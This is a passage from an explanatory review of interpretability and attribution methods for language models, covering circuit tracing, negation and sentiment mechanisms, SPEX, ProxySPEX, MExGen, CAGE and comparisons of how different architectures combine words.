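The feature labels depend on researchers' judgement. Ameisen and colleagues at first wrongly thought that the feature for numbers ending in 6 and 9 represented sums ending in 5. Features can also be narrower than the concepts researchers want to identify. Ameisen and colleagues tried twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them, so they group features by hand. Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

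### Using the model's own neurons

Anthropic released tools for open models in *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). Neuronpedia, a site that hosts the graphs, describes replications by researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups. *CLT-Forge* (2026) is a software library for training the substitute models and building the graphs. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies the approach to a Gemma model that processes images and text, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit.

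In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace influence through the original neurons of Llama 3.1 8B rather than through a substitute. They hold attention weights and divisors fixed only to estimate which neurons matter, then test the selected neurons in the unaltered model.

One test used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which the model should continue with "have" rather than "has". When all but about 200 neurons were set to their averages, the model kept nearly all of its preference for the right verb. Setting those 200 to their averages instead removed nearly all of it. Arora and colleagues also repeated the city-state-capital case and found small sets of neurons for steps such as mapping a city to its state.

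This seems to conflict with the finding by Ameisen and colleagues that neurons were clearly worse than their features on every measure. But the two teams used different models, and Arora and colleagues mainly asked how few units control a behaviour. They compared neurons with features from sparse autoencoders, which are another kind of substitute. A small set of neurons can control the choice of verb even if the individual neurons have no clear meaning. Using neurons avoids the substitute's copying errors, but researchers still have to work out what the neurons do.

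### Word pieces become words

Other researchers look for a particular stage of combination instead of tracing a whole decision. Models often receive words in pieces ("unhappiness" may arrive as "un", "h" and "appiness"), so the first stage is joining those pieces into words, before words combine into phrases.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, studied how Llama2-7B assembles words from their pieces. They split words that normally have their own token, such as "cats" into "ca" and "ts", and compared the last piece's hidden state with the vectors for all the tokens in the model's vocabulary. By layer 15, the closest vector was the one for the original whole word in more than 80% of cases. With spelling mistakes instead of clean splits, the figure was about 40%.

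Kaplan and colleagues used a different test for words that have no single token in the model's vocabulary. They took the hidden state of such a word's last token and inserted it into a new prompt that asked the model to repeat the word. With states from layers 5 to 7, the model reproduced the whole word in up to 64% of cases. No layer worked for 23% of the words, so the model doesn't always assemble a word into a single vector.

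Attention appears to gather the pieces of a word first. The last piece attends strongly to the earlier ones in the first two or three layers, and very little after that. Feed-forward layers then add a vector that resembles the whole word. When Kaplan and colleagues removed those additions, which occurred in about 5% of layers, recovery of the word fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of random additions had little effect.

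The method partly guarantees that result, because removing vectors that resemble a word makes the hidden state resemble it less. A second test avoids this problem by measuring what the model can do with the word. The model receives country names split in two and has to name their capitals.

| Feed-forward additions removed | Correct capitals |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Random ones | 74% |
| Those resembling the country's name | 41% |

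The gap between 74% and 41% is good evidence that the model uses the assembled name. It also means that masking a token such as "ts" interferes with recognising a word, which has to happen before any phrase can be interpreted. The leaves of an explanation tree should therefore be whole words, even though the model's input consists of tokens.

### Two ways to compute "not"

A model could complete "An animal that is not an amphibian is a" in two ways. It could promote animals in general and suppress amphibians such as "frog", or it could form a joint representation of "not an amphibian" that directly promotes answers such as "mammal".

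Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, looked for both mechanisms using 648 prompt pairs made from 162 questions. The two prompts in each pair differed only in a negation, and the models had to prefer the correct one of two answers. They also blocked late attention layers by letting the last token attend only to itself and to the first token, which carries no meaning.

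| Measure (%) | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct without negation | 95.2 | 96.3 |
| Correct with negation | 50.5 | 45.2 |
| Correct with negation, late attention blocked | 67.8 | 65.9 |
| Negation shifts the preference the right way | 97.4 | 95.1 |

The models nearly always responded to the negation, but often not strongly enough to change the answer. Some late attention layers favoured answers associated with the negated word, as in "An animal that cannot fly is a bird". Blocking these layers helped. The figures in the table may be somewhat optimistic, because they use whichever starting layer worked best on these same questions.

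Zhou and colleagues looked for the mechanism that handles negation correctly, starting with the hidden state at the position of the negated word. By layer 4 of Llama, they could tell almost perfectly from that state whether "not" had come before. They then blocked attention in a few layers at a time. Accuracy dropped sharply when they blocked the layers around 14 and rose when they blocked those around 17.

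Finally, they projected the attention outputs of layers 10 to 18 onto the vocabulary to see which tokens each output promoted or suppressed. The outputs promoted "solid" for "not gas" and "America" for "not in Asia". According to a language model acting as judge, a token related to the negated phrase was among the ten most promoted in at least one layer for more than 80% of examples, and the original concept was among the most suppressed tokens for more than 30%.

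Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models use both mechanisms but rely more on construction. The 80% figure comes from a generous test, since the judge has 90 chances to find a match, with ten tokens from each of nine layers. The peak in matches at layer 14, where blocking attention does the most damage, is more convincing. When they looked for individual features in later layers, they found interpretable ones that promoted the right concept for only 8 of about 20 examples.

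*Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (Al Mofael, Kuhn and colleagues, 2026) traces negation in GPT-2 small to a few attention heads in layers 4 to 6. Disabling these heads made the model less sensitive to negation on the paper's own sentences, by the paper's measure, but slightly more sensitive on an outside benchmark. The heads clearly affect the output, but the experiments don't establish that their function is to process negation.

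### Sentiment stored at commas

To classify the sentiment of a longer text, a language model has to move information from the words that express sentiment to the position where it makes its prediction. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) identified a circuit of nine attention heads that does this for simple film reviews in GPT-2 small. Some heads moved sentiment information directly from words such as "horrible" to the final position, while others first collected it at the neutral word "movie".

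They measured sentiment along a single direction $d$ in the hidden state, found by comparing positive and negative adjectives. The product $h \cdot d$ gives the sentiment reading of a hidden state $h$. They tracked this reading at the negated word in 27 short examples. With one way of finding the direction, the reading changed sign between layers 1 and 10 in 96% of cases. In "I don't like you", "like" started positive and became negative. This is only a correlation, but it shows the network's representation of a word changing as it incorporates context, which a tree omits because its leaf for "like" keeps one score.

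Tigges and colleagues also tested whether models use this direction. The published version of their paper, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2024), gives accuracy figures for Pythia-2.8b, a larger generative model. The researchers took SST reviews that the model classified correctly and that contained a comma, then replaced parts of the model's hidden states with averages.

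| Part replaced | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| A random direction, at every token | over 99% |
| The sentiment direction, at every token | 62% |
| The sentiment direction, at commas only | 82% |
| The whole hidden state, at commas only | 81% |

Removing one direction eliminated most of the model's accuracy above the 50% expected by chance, and nearly half of that loss came from the commas. Replacing everything at the commas did barely more damage than replacing sentiment alone, which suggests that the commas contribute mostly sentiment to this task.

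Punctuation becomes more important relative to the phrase before it when more text follows. In short stories about people who love or hate parties, Tigges and colleagues swapped the information that attention reads from either the opening phrases or the full stops after them. Swapping it at the full stops had 0.29 times the effect of swapping it at the phrases with no extra text, and 1.15 times the effect after 22 tokens of irrelevant text.

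A comma's hidden state is a little like a higher node in a tree, because it combines several words. But it can draw on everything earlier in the text, so it needn't correspond to the clause the comma closes. A single direction may also be too simple a description of sentiment. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) separates a shared sentiment direction from further structure that depends on how a word is used.

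The three stages come from different models and tasks, so they don't yet form a single sequence from word pieces to a decision. But they show that combination happens at particular places in a Transformer and that a later position can hold the result.

### A graph and a tree for the same prompt

An input tree for the Dallas prompt could show that "Dallas" and "capital" raise the score for "Austin" more together than separately, but not the intermediate step, "Texas", because that word isn't in the prompt. The graph includes this step, which researchers can change to test the explanation.

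Suppose two models handle negation differently. One builds a feature for "not good", and the other suppresses its feature for "good". If both models still produce the same score for each subset of the words, any tree built from those scores will be the same for both. Contextual decomposition might distinguish the models because it follows the network's internal arithmetic, but it gives only a score for each phrase, not the steps that produced it.

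A graph can also contain separate features for overlapping phrases such as "not good" and "very good", which no tree can show together. But a graph doesn't give every phrase a score, so readers can't trace a sentence from words to decision as easily as they can with a tree.

With occlusion, the tree has the practical advantage of needing no substitute model or labels for internal features, and every score comes from running the real model. However, occlusion requires choosing what replaces a missing word, and that choice can distort the scores. Building a graph avoids this choice because it uses the original prompt unchanged, but testing the graph requires a similar choice about what replaces a feature.

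*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) offers the closest existing comparison. It presents ELIA, a web application built around the language model OLMo-2 that runs word attribution and circuit tracing on the same prompt. For "The capital of France is", the attribution picks out "France", while the circuit shows features for country-related terms followed by features for geographical knowledge. A second AI model labels the features, which reduces manual work. But ELIA scores single words and doesn't build a tree, so it can't show whether a strong interaction between input words corresponds to a particular feature.

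One could test that by taking two words that interact strongly in a tree, such as "not" and "good", and finding a feature that is active only when both are present. The next step would be to switch the feature off and recalculate $v(\text{not good}) - v(\text{not}) - v(\text{good})$. The two single-word scores can't change, because the feature was already inactive for those inputs. If the interaction shrinks towards zero, it depends on the feature. If it doesn't, the network computes the interaction somewhere else, perhaps in its attention weights or in the part of the computation that the error nodes cover.

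## Explaining large language models that generate text

A sentiment classifier directly outputs the score $v$ that the earlier methods start from. A generative model generates its answer one token at a time, and each token becomes part of the input for the next. Anyone explaining the answer must first choose which number to use as $v$, which pieces of text to score, and whether the model's own earlier words count as input.

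### Three explanations of one translation

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, illustrates these choices with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The same attribution method, integrated gradients, gives a different map for each of these questions:

- What helped the model predict "noir", counting everything that came before it? Most of the credit goes to "Le chien est".
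- Which words of the prompt explain "noir", given the French words already written? The credit goes to "black".
- Which words of the prompt explain the whole French sentence? The scores now describe the prompt's effect on all four French words together.

Each map is a reasonable answer to the question it was made to address. Nguyen proposes that every explanation state which score it explains, what it holds fixed, which output it covers, how the model generated that output, and which features can receive credit.

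Confusing the questions can lead a developer to work on the wrong problem. Suppose a model's summary contains an invented fact, and an attribution map attributes it mostly to the summary's preceding words. The map only shows what helped predict the next token, so a passage in the source document may still have led the model to the false claim. A developer who concludes from the map that the document played no part commits what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

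Nguyen measured the effect on OLMoE-1B-7B, using short answers to 120 general-knowledge questions. The model's own generated words received 29% of the credit, the question 25%, and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to tokens that only mark the conversation's format. Holding the generated words fixed also changed which prompt tokens ranked highest. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.63, and nearly half of the top five tokens differed.

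The choice of score matters about as much. Nguyen explained the same token through its raw score, its probability and the logarithm of that probability, and the resulting word rankings correlated at only 0.47 to 0.62. The probability and its logarithm have proportional gradients at any single input, so they would rank the words identically there. Their rankings differ because integrated gradients follows a path from a blank input, and using the probability gives more weight to the parts of that path where the token is already likely.

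### Turning an answer into a number

If the model reveals its probabilities, a common choice is the average log-probability of the original answer. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, define it like this:

$$v(S) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p(y_t \mid y_{<t},\, x_S)$$

Here $y$ is the original answer of $\ell$ tokens, and $x_S$ is the prompt with only the units in $S$ kept. The model computes how likely the original answer is given $x_S$, without generating a new one, so the score can fall when masking makes the model prefer a different wording with the same meaning.

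To explain correctness instead, one can subtract the log-probability of a wrong answer from that of the right one. This works well for true-or-false questions but less well for open questions, which have many right and wrong answers.

### Following influence through the model's own reasoning

Keeping the model's original output in place can hide the prompt's influence when the model reasons in steps. Suppose a prompt says that Ann has 3 apples, buys 4 and eats 2. The model writes "3 + 4 = 7" and then "7 − 2 = 5". If we mask "Ann has 3 apples" but leave "3 + 4 = 7" in place, the model can still work out the 5, so the masked words seem irrelevant.

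Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address this with a method called CAGE. It builds a graph whose nodes are pieces of text, usually sentences, and not the internal features used in circuit tracing. For each generated sentence, an ordinary attribution method scores everything that came before it. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest to add up to 1. The apple problem might give these shares (the numbers are invented):

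| Generated sentence | has 3 | buys 4 | eats 2 | "3 + 4 = 7" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "3 + 4 = 7" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
| "7 − 2 = 5" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Earlier methods ignore the last column, so they credit the answer only to "eats 2". CAGE passes the 0.6 back to the sentences behind "3 + 4 = 7", which gives "has 3" and "buys 4" 0.3 each and leaves "eats 2" with 0.4. If $A$ is the matrix of direct shares, the total influence along all paths is

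$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I-A)^{-1}$$

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on two Llama 3 and two Qwen 3 models with three to eight billion parameters, using five underlying attribution methods. Their headline result, an average gain of 40%, is for a measure called coverage, tested on mathematical word problems. A sentence needed for the solution counts as covered if it gets between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share of the credit. This measure rewards explanations for being plausible, whether or not they are accurate, because the model may not rely equally on all the needed sentences.

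The deletion tests are better evidence. Walker and Ewetz removed the highest-ranked prompt sentences first and measured how quickly the original answer became less likely. CAGE beat the version without the graph in every comparison, but by smaller margins, with average gains of 16% on the mathematical problems and 11% on two other tasks.

The rescaling also hides the size of the raw scores. Scores of 0.01 and 0.03 become shares of 0.25 and 0.75, so an answer the model had memorized would seem to depend entirely on the prompt. Setting negative scores to zero removes any earlier step that made the final answer less likely, such as a mistake the model later corrected. Walker and Ewetz report that relaxing either rule made the results substantially worse, because signed influences cancel or grow unstable along the paths.

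### The number of possible groups

Listing every subset is hard even for 20 units. A 1,000-word prompt has 499,500 pairs of words and about 166 million groups of three, so checking even the pairs is impractical when each check needs several runs of a large model.

Scoring sentences instead of words reduces the work. If those 1,000 words form 40 sentences, there are only 780 pairs of sentences, but the explanation misses interactions between words in the same sentence. A method that keeps words as its units has to avoid checking most of the groups.

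### SPEX: assuming that few interactions matter

Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, assume that a small number of interactions determine most of the model's output. They approximate $v$ with a short list $K$ of word groups, each with a Fourier coefficient $F(T)$:

$$\hat v(S) = \sum_{T \in K} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T)$$

A group adds its coefficient if an even number of its words are present and subtracts it if the number is odd. In the running example, only four of the eight coefficients are nonzero.

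| Group | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| not | 1.25 |
| not, good | −1.25 |
| not, very | −0.25 |
| not, very, good | 0.25 |

The two largest coefficients alone predict 2.5 for "good" and "very good", −2.5 for "not good" and "not very good", and 0 for everything else. They capture the negation and miss only the effect of "very". Their $R^2$, the share of the variation in the model's scores that they predict, is 0.96, compared with 0.48 for the best explanation with one number per word.

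SPEX finds the large coefficients without checking every group:

1. It runs the model on 256 masked prompts, chosen so that the results can be converted into 256 totals. Each of the $2^n$ coefficients contributes to exactly one total. If few coefficients are large, most totals contain at most one of them.
2. It flips a fixed set of words in every mask, so that present words become absent and absent ones present, and runs the model again. A coefficient changes sign if the flip affects an odd number of its words.
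3. It repeats this with other flips. The pattern of sign changes identifies the group, much as a barcode identifies a product.
4. It subtracts the coefficients it has found from the other totals that contain them, which can reveal more.

The flips come from an error-correcting code, a technique for recovering a message from a noisy signal. The code lets SPEX identify a group even when smaller coefficients corrupt some of the signs. It also reduces the number of rounds needed for 1,000 words from 1,000, if each word were flipped separately, to 55. The unflipped round brings this to 56, and SPEX uses three separate sets of masks, so the total is 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs.

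Kang and colleagues tested SPEX on film reviews with DistilBERT, a small relative of BERT. They used a three-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 for two question-answering tasks: DROP, which requires counting or arithmetic, and HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several articles. The table compares SPEX with LIME, which gives each unit one number.

| Task | Units | Model runs | $R^2$, LIME | $R^2$, SPEX |
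|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 32–63 words | 21,504–27,648 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Reviews | 256–511 words | 35,328–39,168 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Reviews | 1,024–2,047 words | about 43,000 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| DROP | 512–1,023 words | 39,168–43,008 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| HotpotQA | 64–127 sentences | 27,648–31,488 | 0.53 | 0.63 |

SPEX does better in every row, but its lead shrinks on longer reviews. When a prompt is short enough for a method to list all the pairs or triples, that method can work just as well as SPEX. On HotpotQA prompts of 32 to 63 sentences, for example, a method that fits all the pairs reached 0.59, compared with 0.57 for SPEX.

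On HotpotQA, the groups SPEX found also overlapped with the sentences people had marked as necessary. But *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) points out that the human labels don't show how the marked items combine. The overlap therefore shows that SPEX finds relevant text but doesn't show whether it finds the right interactions.

### A trolley going the wrong way

In one case study, Kang and colleagues changed the trolley problem so that the trolley is heading away from the five people. Pulling the lever is pointless and, according to the prompt, might strain the reader, who hasn't stretched. Yet GPT-4o mini answered "False" to the statement "You should not pull the lever" 92.1% of the time.

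Kang and colleagues used the log-probability of "True" minus that of "False" as $v$. Single-word Shapley values attributed most of the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction among "pulling", "lever" and both occurrences of "trolley", and Kang and colleagues suggest that these words trigger the familiar version of the puzzle. That is a reasonable guess, but they didn't test it by rewording the prompt.

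They did make such a change for the Llama model, which was right only 11.8% of the time. SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the sentence about stretching, although that sentence should make the right answer easier. Deleting the sentence raised accuracy to 20.8%. This result supports SPEX's scores for the individual words, but it doesn't test the interactions, which are the reason for using SPEX.

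### Prompts with half their words missing

SPEX's $R^2$ values come from 10,000 random masks per text, each of which removes about half of the units. For a 1,000-word review, nearly every mask leaves between 450 and 550 words. None of these texts resembles the original review or anything a person would write. A high $R^2$ shows that SPEX can predict how the model responds to such fragments, but it may be weak evidence that SPEX can predict the effect of small changes to the real prompt.

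This can matter a lot for long chains of reasoning. Suppose a model reaches the right answer only if ten particular sentences are all present. In terms of dividends, this is a single interaction, but it corresponds to 1,024 equally small Fourier coefficients. Only about one random mask in 1,024 keeps all ten sentences, so SPEX would have almost no variation to explain, even though removing any of the ten from the real prompt changes the answer. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when the interactions aren't sparse, but whether this example is sparse depends on whether we count dividends or Fourier coefficients.

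### ProxySPEX: building large interactions from smaller ones

Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, reduce the number of runs by also assuming that if a large group of words interacts strongly, some of its smaller subgroups probably do too. When they removed one word at a time from the strongest interactions, the smaller group was also among the strongest more than 80% of the time. However, they measured this on 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, using DistilBERT and the image-text model CLIP, neither of which generates text.

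ProxySPEX first runs the language model on randomly masked inputs. It then trains many small decision trees to predict the results, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones. Finally, it converts the trees exactly into Fourier coefficients and keeps the largest. About 200 coefficients were enough to match the accuracy of the full set.

Decision trees suit this assumption because they choose one word at a time. In the running example, "not" changes the score by −2.5 on average, while the effects of "very" and "good" average to zero, so a tree would split on "not" first. After that split, the effect of "good" becomes clear, and then the effect of "very". The tree reaches the three-word interaction without checking every group of words.

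This shortcut fails when no single word is informative on its own. If two words raise the score when both or neither are present and lower it when only one is, each word's average effect is zero, so the tree has no basis for splitting on either. Butler and colleagues found the same weakness when they tested invented functions that contained five-word interactions but no effects from smaller groups of those words.

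For a prompt of 100 sentences, Butler and colleagues tested ProxySPEX with about 1,300 to 5,300 runs and estimated that SPEX would need about 20,000. Across four datasets, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs about 15% to 25% better than an additive explanation. On the film reviews and captions, it matched SPEX with about a tenth of the runs, but finished only three to five times faster because training the trees also takes time.

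ProxySPEX can list overlapping groups of words, such as "not good" and "not very", because its hierarchy isn't a tree of phrases. Both teams acknowledge that long lists of interactions are hard to interpret.

### From sentences to words

MExGen, a method from Monteiro Paes and colleagues, searches from coarse to fine, as AttriBoT does with paragraphs and sentences. It first scores whole sentences, then splits only the most important ones into phrases or words and scores these smaller units alongside the remaining sentences.

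For a document of 40 sentences with 25 words each, MExGen could mask each sentence, split the two highest-scoring sentences into words, and then mask each of those 50 words and the other 38 sentences. That takes 128 model runs, compared with 1,000 for masking every word. Its other scoring methods need more runs, but the total still grows only linearly with the number of units.

L-SHAP averages a unit's effect over different masked combinations of its close neighbours. C-LIME works like LIME but masks only a few units at a time. Both methods keep most of the prompt intact, so the masked text is more realistic than SPEX's half-empty prompts. But they give each unit a single score and don't report interactions.

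Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested MExGen on summarisation and question answering, using models with 306 million to 20 billion parameters. MExGen ranked the relevant parts of the input highest more often than two existing tools did. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) later applied it to three chat models with seven or eight billion parameters, splitting only the top-ranked sentence into words.

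Like HETSG, MExGen can miss units that matter only in combination. If a contract states a deadline in two distant sentences, masking either one alone doesn't change the output, so MExGen never scores the words inside them. SPEX could detect the redundancy as an interaction, but it would need much more computation.

### Letting the reader choose the groups

Boyle and colleagues let users choose the groups in CafGa partly because fixed levels such as sentences and words may not match the units that matter. The tool masks random combinations of these groups and estimates each group's Shapley value by regression.

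In one example, GPT-4o mini correctly declines to recommend a restaurant to a customer who won't eat raw meat. Sentence scores highlight the customer's preference and the menu description. The user then separates phrases such as "specialize in steak tartare" and "signature and only dish" to check whether the model used those details. The new groups raise the explanation's fidelity from 0.77 to 0.96. Fidelity is based on how quickly the answer changes as the top-scored groups are removed or restored.

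The result depends on which words the user chooses to isolate. Someone who expects "steak tartare" to matter will isolate it, while an unexpected cue may stay hidden inside a larger group. CafGa also gives each group a separate score, so it doesn't show that the menu and the customer's preference matter only in combination.

### When the model returns only text

Probabilities aren't available for some commercial models, so the score must be computed from the generated text alone. CafGa requests ten answers for each masked prompt and counts how many meet a condition, such as containing "no". If the true probability is 0.5, the estimate from ten answers has a standard error of about 0.16. This noise is tolerable when scoring a few large groups but is a serious problem when measuring small interactions.

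Sampling several answers per run also takes many requests. For the 47-word trolley prompt, SPEX needs 27,648 runs at its main setting, so ten answers per run would take 276,480 requests. Kang and colleagues avoided this repeated sampling because GPT-4o mini returned log-probabilities.

MExGen can instead use another model to check whether each new answer means the same thing as the original. Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that some of these comparisons gave explanations close to those from log-probabilities. Because the model being explained generates a new answer each time, these explanations also include the prompt's effects on any intermediate reasoning. But a comparison based on general similarity may barely distinguish "the drug is safe" from "the drug is not safe". If so, the sentence in the prompt that determines which answer the model gives would get almost no credit.

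Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, explain a language model's answers without querying the model at explanation time. They collect prompts and the model's answers, and train a small network to recognise which belong together. A second network then learns to select the prompt sentences that best match a chosen sentence of the answer. They built versions for GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B.

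For GPT-4o mini's answers to conversational questions, other language models rated the top selected sentence highly 64% to 75% of the time. For biographies written by Llama, the top selected sentence agreed with the result of masking one sentence at a time in 58% of cases. This agreement is weak evidence, because a rule that only matched words between the prompt and the answer scored 100% on the same test.

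Rezaee and colleagues describe their method as observational, not causal. It learns which prompt sentences usually go with which answers, so it may credit a sentence because the answer repeats its content, even if the model would have given the same answer without that sentence. It is also likely to miss an unusual influence that appears in only one prompt, and such influences are often why someone wants an explanation.

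## Comparing architectures with the same measures

Running one method on several networks can show whether they combine words differently. Attributing a difference to architecture requires networks that differ in little else, and most published comparisons don't meet that condition.

### Four networks and three tasks

Guan and colleagues trained four networks on SST-2, CoLA and QQP. QQP is a set of question pairs from the website Quora, and a model has to decide whether the two questions in each pair mean the same thing.

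| Task | BERT | Transformer | LSTM | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, accuracy (%) | 93.2 | 82.5 | 84.9 | 82.0 |
| CoLA, correlation | 0.611 | 0.156 | 0.130 | 0.099 |
| QQP, accuracy (%) | 91.3 | 76.4 | 86.6 | 81.0 |

They then measured the word information in the hidden state that feeds each network's output. Across 100 sentences from SST-2, BERT relied most often on words such as "film", "little" and "comedy", while the other three usually relied on words such as "and", "the" and "a". The LSTM and the CNN tended to keep runs of consecutive words, whereas BERT and the Transformer kept separate pieces from different parts of the sentence.

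The layer-by-layer comparison uses a single sentence, which praises a film as a "rare bird". BERT dropped "to" and "it" first, dropped "enough" near the end, and kept "charm" and "memorable". The Transformer barely distinguished "to" from "bird". The LSTM concentrated on the first half of the sentence and lost "memorable". The CNN had no comparable sequence of layers because it applies filters of four widths side by side.

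Only BERT was pre-trained, so its success at ignoring "the" and "a" may have little to do with its architecture. Guan and colleagues attribute it to the pre-training. Pre-training also confounds their finding that the information in BERT's layers changed less during training than the information in the LSTM's, because BERT had done most of its learning before they started measuring.

Leaving BERT out makes the comparison fairer, because the other three networks learned from the same data without pre-training and had similar accuracy on SST-2. The Transformer still picked out scattered words, while the LSTM and CNN kept runs of neighbouring words. The CNN result is unsurprising, since its wider filters can only respond to such runs. Nothing in an LSTM's design forces it to keep whole runs, so its result is more informative.

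Li and colleagues describe how one expert used their tool to compare two models that both had some pre-training, BERT and an LSTM that took its input from ELMo. The LSTM reached 88.5% on SST-2, about five points below BERT. On the sarcastic review about a contest script, where BERT had used the distant "if", the LSTM passed information mostly between nearby words and got the right answer from strongly negative words such as "reject" and "bad". LSTMs may therefore still rely mostly on nearby words after pre-training, although this is one person's reading of one sentence, and the two models' pre-training differed.

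### Trees and grammar

Zhang and colleagues built interaction trees for five networks and compared them with a parser's grammatical trees for the same sentences. They used F1, on a scale from 0 to 100, to measure how much the word groups in the two trees overlapped. The table also includes three methods that build trees without a network. A right-branching tree joins the last two words first and then adds the remaining words one at a time, moving left. A left-branching tree starts with the first two words and moves right.

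| Source of the tree | F1, CoLA | F1, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 36.1 | 17.7 |
| ELMo | 15.4 | 16.7 |
| CNN | 15.2 | 11.7 |
| LSTM | 12.7 | 29.1 |
| Transformer | 3.5 | 23.5 |
| Random | 15.1 | 16.3 |
| Always left-branching | 2.7 | 12.3 |
| Always right-branching | 60.5 | 47.4 |

The right-branching rule beats every network because English sentences mostly branch that way. In "saw the old man", for example, "old" and "man" join first, then "the", then "saw". Zhang and colleagues conclude that the interactions in these networks have little to do with syntax. This conclusion fits most of the table, but BERT on CoLA and the LSTM on SST-2 score well above random.

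These figures don't support ranking the architectures by how grammatical their trees are. The LSTM has the highest overlap of the five on SST-2 but falls below random on CoLA. The widest gap on CoLA is between BERT and the plain Transformer, which share a basic design, so training must matter a great deal. But pre-training alone doesn't guarantee a grammatical tree, since ELMo was also pre-trained and did no better than random.

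The Transformer's score of 3.5 on CoLA is suspiciously close to the left-branching score. Zhang and colleagues observed that it tended to combine neighbouring groups in sequence, which could produce a left-branching tree. A network that has learned almost nothing could also produce one if the program breaks ties from left to right. Guan and colleagues' Transformer had learned very little on CoLA, and if this one was similar, its tree may reflect the program's tie-breaking more than what the network learned.

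In the CoLA trees, BERT usually joined noun phrases first and added the subject near the end. ELMo and the LSTM often made small groups around an article or preposition, some sensible, such as "the earth", and some odd, such as "vacation in". On SST-2, most of the networks' trees grouped emotionally charged words early. The architectures are similar in this respect, but the task rewards any network for finding those words.

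### "Not a bad"

Chen and colleagues used HEDGE to compare BERT with an LSTM on a positive film review containing the phrase "not a bad". BERT classified the review correctly, and its tree showed "not a bad" as a positive phrase after the first cut. The LSTM's tree showed no such reversal, and "bad" pushed the prediction to negative. The same thing happened with "never fails" in another review. Shuffling the words of the top-scored phrase also hurt BERT's predictions more than the LSTM's or the CNN's.

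Both reviews are cases where BERT was right and the LSTM wrong, so they can't show how often the LSTM misses a negation. Training is again a confound, because all of BERT was pre-trained but only the LSTM's word vectors were. Murdoch and colleagues' LSTM apparently learned to reverse phrases such as "isn't a bad film", so this LSTM's failure on "not a bad" is not a limit of LSTMs in general.

### Learning to group words

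An LSTM reads from left to right and has no built-in notion of a phrase. Saphra and Lopez (2020), in *LSTMS Compose—and Learn—Bottom-Up*, asked whether it nevertheless learns to combine words along grammatical lines. They used contextual decomposition to measure how far the contribution of two words differs from the sum of their separate contributions:

$$DI(A,B) = \frac{\lVert h_{A\cup B} - (h_A + h_B)\rVert}{\lVert h_{A\cup B}\rVert}$$

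Here $h_A$ is the part of the hidden state that the decomposition assigns to $A$. If two words contribute (3, 0) and (0, 2) separately but (3, 4) together, the joint contribution differs from the sum of the separate ones by (0, 2), and $DI$ is 2/5 = 0.4. Doubling every number in the hidden state leaves the ratio unchanged.

Saphra and Lopez measured $DI$ in a one-layer LSTM trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia text. In "Socrates asked the student trick questions", the word "trick" is one grammatical link from "questions" and four from "the". Among word pairs equally far apart in the sentence, $DI$ generally fell as the number of links grew. They caution that some of this decline could come from the regular, right-branching order of English.

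They also studied how such habits arise, using artificial text with a rule like "either ... or". An opening symbol always led to a closing symbol after a span of other symbols. In one version, these spans were also common outside the rule, so the network could learn them separately. In the other, they occurred only inside the rule.

The LSTM learned the link between the two symbols sooner when the spans were familiar, but it then failed to predict the closing symbol after a new span. The interaction between the opening symbol and the span was also much stronger in this version. Saphra and Lopez conclude that the LSTM builds long-range relations on top of short sequences it has already learned.

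For Transformers, Murty, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing Intrinsic Compositionality in Transformers with Tree Projections*, measured how closely the network's computation resembles a tree. In a strictly tree-like computation, the vector for "red apples" would be the same in every sentence. Jin and colleagues required this kind of context independence from an explanation's scores, whereas Murty and colleagues tested whether the model itself has it:

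1. Compute a vector for every span $p$ in a sentence $S$ as usual. Call it $v_p^S$.
2. Compute the vector again while blocking attention to words outside the span. Call it $\tilde{v}_p$.
3. Search for the tree $T$ whose spans change least between the two:

$$\mathrm{SCI}(S,T) = \sum_{p \in T} d(v_p^S, \tilde{v}_p)$$

4. Subtract this total from the average total for random trees. The result measures how tree-like the network is.

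The comparison with random trees is necessary because a network that ignored context altogether would fit every tree perfectly.

Murty and colleagues trained eight Transformer encoders, with two to six layers, to translate sentences into logical formulas, carry out nested instructions on lists, or turn geography questions into database queries. Seven of the eight became more tree-like during training. On the first two tasks, their trees also moved closer to the correct grammatical ones. For the logical formulas and the geography questions, a network's tree-likeness predicted its accuracy on new combinations of familiar words better than its ordinary test accuracy did.

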